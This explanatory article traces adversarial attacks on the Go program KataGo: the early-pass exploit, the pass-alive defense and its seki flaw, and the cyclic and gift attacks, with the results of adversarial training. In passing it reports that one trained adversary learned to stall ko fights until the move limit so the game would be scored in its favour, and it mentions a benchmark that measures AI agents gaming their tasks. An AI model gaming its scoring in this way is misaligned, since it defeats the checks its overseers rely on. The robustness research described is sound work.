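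Wang had said on LessWrong that the team was working on attacks that did not rely on a technicality, and that early results were promising. The person who started the OGS thread wanted to see a "true" attack on KataGo but doubted that one was possible. On 30 November 2022, they updated the opening post to say that a new version of the paper had much better attacks. The cyclic attack beat KataGo even when it could not pass early and searched enough to be superhuman.

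A LessWrong commenter who looked at one of the new games saw KataGo make a very serious blunder and thought this answered the complaint about winning on a technicality. The commenter expected that many readers of the first version had doubted that a convincing attack was possible without a rules technicality or a KataGo with hardly any search. A later LessWrong post, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, recalls its author's surprise at the November announcement and describes the result against KataGo with heavy search.

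ummicantthinkof1 had been unsure whether KataGo had another weakness. The new attack showed that it did, and supported Gleave's view that search would not always correct the network's mistakes. It also made the pass attack look less like an isolated oddity, since the same method had now found two different weaknesses. But the pass attack still works only under a rule that counts dead stones and against a KataGo that barely searches.

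The pass attack was the only result in the first version of the paper, but the researchers gave it much less space afterward. The abstract of the 2023 version by Wang and colleagues refers to "serious blunders" and does not mention passing. The pass-adversary gets a short section near the start of the results, and most of its analysis is in an appendix. The paper then turns to the cyclic attack. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Tseng, 2023), one researcher's summary for a general audience, opens with Kellin Pelrine's own win against KataGo and presents a strategy that, unlike the early pass, consistently beats superhuman programs.

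A footnote on FAR AI's website now mentions "a simpler pass-based attack" to explain why the researchers had patched the KataGo network that the cyclic adversary faced. Elsewhere on the site, FAR AI says that the cyclic exploit, unlike the pass exploit, is not trivial to defend against.

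## Does forbidding early passes fix the problem?

Forbidding early passes stops the pass-adversary completely and only slightly reduces KataGo's playing strength. But the network still misjudges the positions that led it to pass, and the ban creates a new weakness. An adversary trained against the patched program also found a different way to win.

### How the defense works

Wang and colleagues added the ban to KataGo's code as a fixed rule, the pass-alive defense. On each turn, the defended program does the following:

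1. It runs its search as usual, or only the policy head if it is playing without search. This gives a probability for every legal move, including a pass.
2. It uses Benson's algorithm to find its own pass-alive territory.
3. It rules out every move inside that territory.
4. If any other legal move is left, it sets the probability of passing to zero and chooses among the remaining moves.
5. If no other legal move is left, it may pass.

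The first version of the paper describes the defense without step 3. The researchers added that step because KataGo could otherwise destroy its own territory. The opponent can't capture a pass-alive group even if its owner always passes, but the owner can make it capturable by filling its eyes. Suppose KataGo gives a pass a probability of 99% and spreads the other 1% over moves it rates as bad. Once the defense removes the pass, KataGo has to choose one of those moves, which might fill one of its own eyes. In the two-eyed corner group shown in the first section, filling an eye would leave Black with seven stones and one liberty, and White could capture them all.

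Step 3 protects only groups that are already pass-alive. If a group surrounds four empty points in a row, KataGo still has to play there when it runs out of moves elsewhere. This does no harm if it picks a point that splits the row into two eyes.

In the 9×9 position used earlier, White has no pass-alive territory, so the defense forbids White from passing. White has to keep playing and can use the extra moves to capture Black's scattered stones. White does not need to capture all of them, because modified Tromp-Taylor rules remove any that end up inside White's pass-alive territory.

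The defended program often has no chance to pass. It must also play in the opponent's territory as long as it has legal moves there. According to FAR AI's page *Cyclic attack*, these games usually end automatically once the whole board is pass-alive.

### Does the pass cause the losses?

The pass-adversary lost all 1,600 games in one test against the defended version of Latest and all 1,000 in another. It had lost one game in 1,048 against the undefended network without search.

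The earlier games showed only that passing and losing went together. In the 250-game sample, KataGo lost every game in which it passed and won the other three. In principle, it might already have been losing for another reason, such as a badly played fight, and the pass might only have ended the game sooner. If so, forbidding the pass in these tests would have made the games longer without changing who won.

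The defense changes only which moves KataGo may choose, leaving the network's weights, the adversary and the scoring rules the same. Since that was enough to reverse the result, the pass must have caused the losses. The additional ban on moves in KataGo's own territory probably does not explain the 1,600-game result, because the first version of the paper already reports that result and describes a defense that restricts only passing.

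The tests do not show why the network favors passing. The defense overrides the policy head's choice but does not correct it, and the value head is presumably still just as overconfident in these positions. The adversary in the tests had trained against a KataGo that could pass, so the results do not show how well the defended program would do against a new adversary.

The defense also works against most of the scripted opponents. The older checkpoint cp127 had lost every game to Edge and Random when playing without search, but it lost to neither after Wang and colleagues added the defense. Only Mirror still occasionally beat the defended versions of cp127 and Latest. The paper does not explain these wins, which cannot come from an early pass.

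### What the defense costs

The researchers measured the loss of strength by playing the defended version of Latest against the undefended one. The defended version won 456 of 1,000 games without search and 461 with 2,048 visits.

Two equally strong programs would each win about 500 of 1,000 games. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap as large as either of these, so the defense probably makes KataGo slightly weaker. A score of 456 wins corresponds to a deficit of about 30 Elo points, roughly a tenth of what KataGo gains from 8 visits of search.

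The effect on game length is much larger. Against the pass-adversary, the average game grew from 95 moves to 421, while a typical professional game lasts 211.

Part of this increase is the intended effect of the defense, since the undefended games were short because KataGo ended them too early. The professional figure is also an imperfect comparison, because professionals usually resign or stop when the result is clear. But a person playing the defended program would notice the difference, because the program keeps playing in games that are clearly won or lost.

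### A position where KataGo should pass

The rule assumes that an extra move never does harm. This is usually true under area scoring, but not in a seki, a standoff in which whoever moves first loses stones. The diagram shows an invented example in the top-left corner of the board. The white stones in the bottom row belong to a large living white group, and the black stones in the bottom row and right-hand column belong to a large living black group.

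```
B  B  .  W  B
B  B  .  W  B
B  B  W  W  B
W  W  B  B  B
```

The six black stones in the corner and the four white stones next to them share two liberties, the two dots, and have no others. If Black plays on one dot, the black group has one liberty left, and White captures all seven stones by playing on the other. If White moves first, Black captures five white stones in the same way. Both players should therefore leave the dots empty and pass.

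If both pass, Black scores six points for the corner stones and White scores four, while the dots count for neither player. If Black has to play on a dot, White captures the group and gets all 12 points. Black goes from two points ahead in this area to 12 behind, a change of 14 points.

The defended program must eventually play in this corner. The dots mark legal moves outside its pass-alive territory, so it is not allowed to pass. It can delay by playing elsewhere, but its opponent can pass until those moves run out. The game will not end automatically either, because groups in a seki are not pass-alive.

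Wang and colleagues give a full-board example of the same problem. KataGo is Black, and the only points still at stake are in a seki in the bottom-left corner, where neither side should move. With 128 visits, the undefended program passes and eventually wins by 8.5 points. The defended program, also with 128 visits, is not allowed to pass, so it plays in the seki. White captures its stones, takes the corner and wins by 25.5 points, a difference of 34 points.

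Search does not solve this, because the defense removes the pass only after the search has finished. The search can correctly find that passing is best, but the program then has to play another move. The search also cannot account for the ban in future positions, because it evaluates them as if passing will be allowed.

The researchers discovered the flaw when they trained another adversary against the defended program, starting from an early KataGo network instead of random weights. This adversary consistently beat the defended program by setting up seki positions, but it lost to the undefended one, so the weakness comes from the defense. The weakness might also explain some of the strength the defended program loses in ordinary games, although the researchers do not report how many of those games involved a seki.

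A narrower rule might avoid the problem. KataGo could count the board before passing and refuse to pass only if its opponent could then win by passing too. This would still block the early pass against the pass-adversary, but it would let KataGo pass in the seki example, where it is 8.5 points ahead. The researchers' scripted opponents already make a similar check before they pass. The rule would need testing to see whether it causes other problems in KataGo.

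### How the fix was received

The researchers had reservations about the defense from the start and put "defense" in quotation marks when they discussed its drawbacks. One drawback was that playing on in decided games frustrates human opponents. The OGS member mentioned earlier had the same concern.

The researchers also objected that the defense relies on knowledge of Go that people had to program in. They considered it a major achievement that AlphaZero did without such knowledge, which its predecessor AlphaGo had used. Benson's algorithm happens to identify territory that is safe to leave alone, but other games may have weaknesses that no simple algorithm can remove. In fields where people have less expertise, they might not know what rule to write.

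Others, reportedly including David Wu, saw little need for a special rule because search already stops this adversary. Search also lets KataGo pass in a seki. A search of 32 visits is enough to stop the pass-adversary, but it requires up to 32 network evaluations per move instead of one. The pass-alive defense is therefore most useful for a program that has to play without search.

### Passing in later work on KataGo

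Later versions of KataGo have several settings that concern passing, but there is no clear evidence that its developers added them because of this exploit. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) list `enablePassingHacks`, `conservativePass` and `fillDameBeforePass` among the settings they turned on for their victims, but they do not explain what these settings do or connect them to the pass attack. The passing change in the release notes discussed earlier has no stated connection to the attack either.

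Whenever Tseng and colleagues trained an adversary against a KataGo with fewer than 100 visits, they still turned on the pass-alive defense to keep the adversary from learning the pass attack again. This was a precaution, so it does not show whether the newer networks would still pass too early.

During this training, the defense made many games last until KataGo's limit of 1,600 moves, so the researchers lowered the limit to 900 on a full-size board. Later, one of their adversaries learned to reach the new limit by prolonging ko fights. KataGo's training normally scores such games as the board stands, and the researchers worried that the adversary could stall in a position that was currently winning but would be losing if play continued. The pass-adversary benefits from an early pass in the same way, because the game is scored on an unfinished board.

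Counting games that reached the limit as losses for the adversary reduced the share of such games from 59% to 22%. Making the penalty larger than for any ordinary loss reduced the share to zero.

This adversary eventually learned what the researchers call the gift attack, which won 91% of its games against a December 2023 version of KataGo with 512 visits. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then needs to recapture one stone. The rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture, so one of the adversary's dead groups becomes alive again. The attack doesn't involve an early pass or a seki. After Wu added examples of it to KataGo's training, it won none of 200 games against a May 2024 network.

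*CheatBench* (2026), a more recent benchmark that measures whether AI agents game their tasks, includes Go positions in which an agent must beat KataGo within eight moves. The agent wins only if KataGo resigns. Two passes in a row do not count as a win, so the agent gains nothing by inducing an early pass, although the benchmark's description does not give this as the reason for the rule.

### From the early pass to the cyclic attack

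Wang and colleagues repeated their attack against the defended program to see whether passing was its only serious weakness. The new adversary started with random weights, as the pass-adversary had. It played opponents that all had the pass-alive defense: first very early KataGo networks, then stronger ones, and finally Latest with more and more search.

The defense did increase the computation needed for the attack. According to Tseng and colleagues, the new adversary first beat Latest without search after 164 days of computation on a V100 graphics processor, about eight times as long as the pass-adversary's whole training run. Some of the difference may come from the new adversary's longer series of opponents. They describe this early version as non-cyclic, so the adversary had already found one way around the ban before it learned the cyclic strategy it is known for.

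The finished cyclic adversary took 2,223 days of computation, 14% of the amount used for KataGo. Much of this went to games against opponents that searched heavily. The adversary won 95.7% of its games against the defended program and 97.3% against the undefended one, with both programs using 4,096 visits. The attack therefore still works when the defense is removed, unlike the one that relied on seki.

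FAR AI's *Game analysis* describes a typical example. KataGo has a large lead and forms a group that loops around and connects to itself. The adversary slowly surrounds this group over more than 100 moves, while KataGo does not detect the danger. KataGo could still save the group with simple moves until move 189, but it doesn't, and loses by 83.5 points.

This mistake is harder to fix than the early pass because there is no single move to forbid. A program would have to recognize that a particular group is in danger and respond in time, and its network gets that kind of judgment wrong. More search is not a reliable fix either, although the first version of the paper had suggested that it might be a viable defense if nobody found a better attack on programs that use it. The cyclic adversary still won 72% of its games against undefended KataGo with 10 million visits, and in some positions KataGo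 failed to find the right move even with a billion.

Wu tried to correct the network through training. Since December 2022, about one in a thousand of KataGo's self-play games has started from a position based on the cyclic attack. FAR AI reports in *Early adversarial training* that a network from May 2023 beat the original cyclic adversary in 94.1% of games without using any search. But after the researchers trained the adversary further against this network, the adversary won 47% of its games even when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

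The same thing happened a year later, when Tseng and colleagues trained a new cyclic adversary against the May 2024 network. It won 75% of its games at 4,096 visits. They also tried nine rounds of alternately training a defender and an attacker, and a program built on a different type of neural network. Both still lost to new versions of the cyclic attack. The defenders usually learned to beat the versions they had trained on, but small changes in the size, position or interior of the loop could make them lose again. People find all these versions about equally easy to stop.
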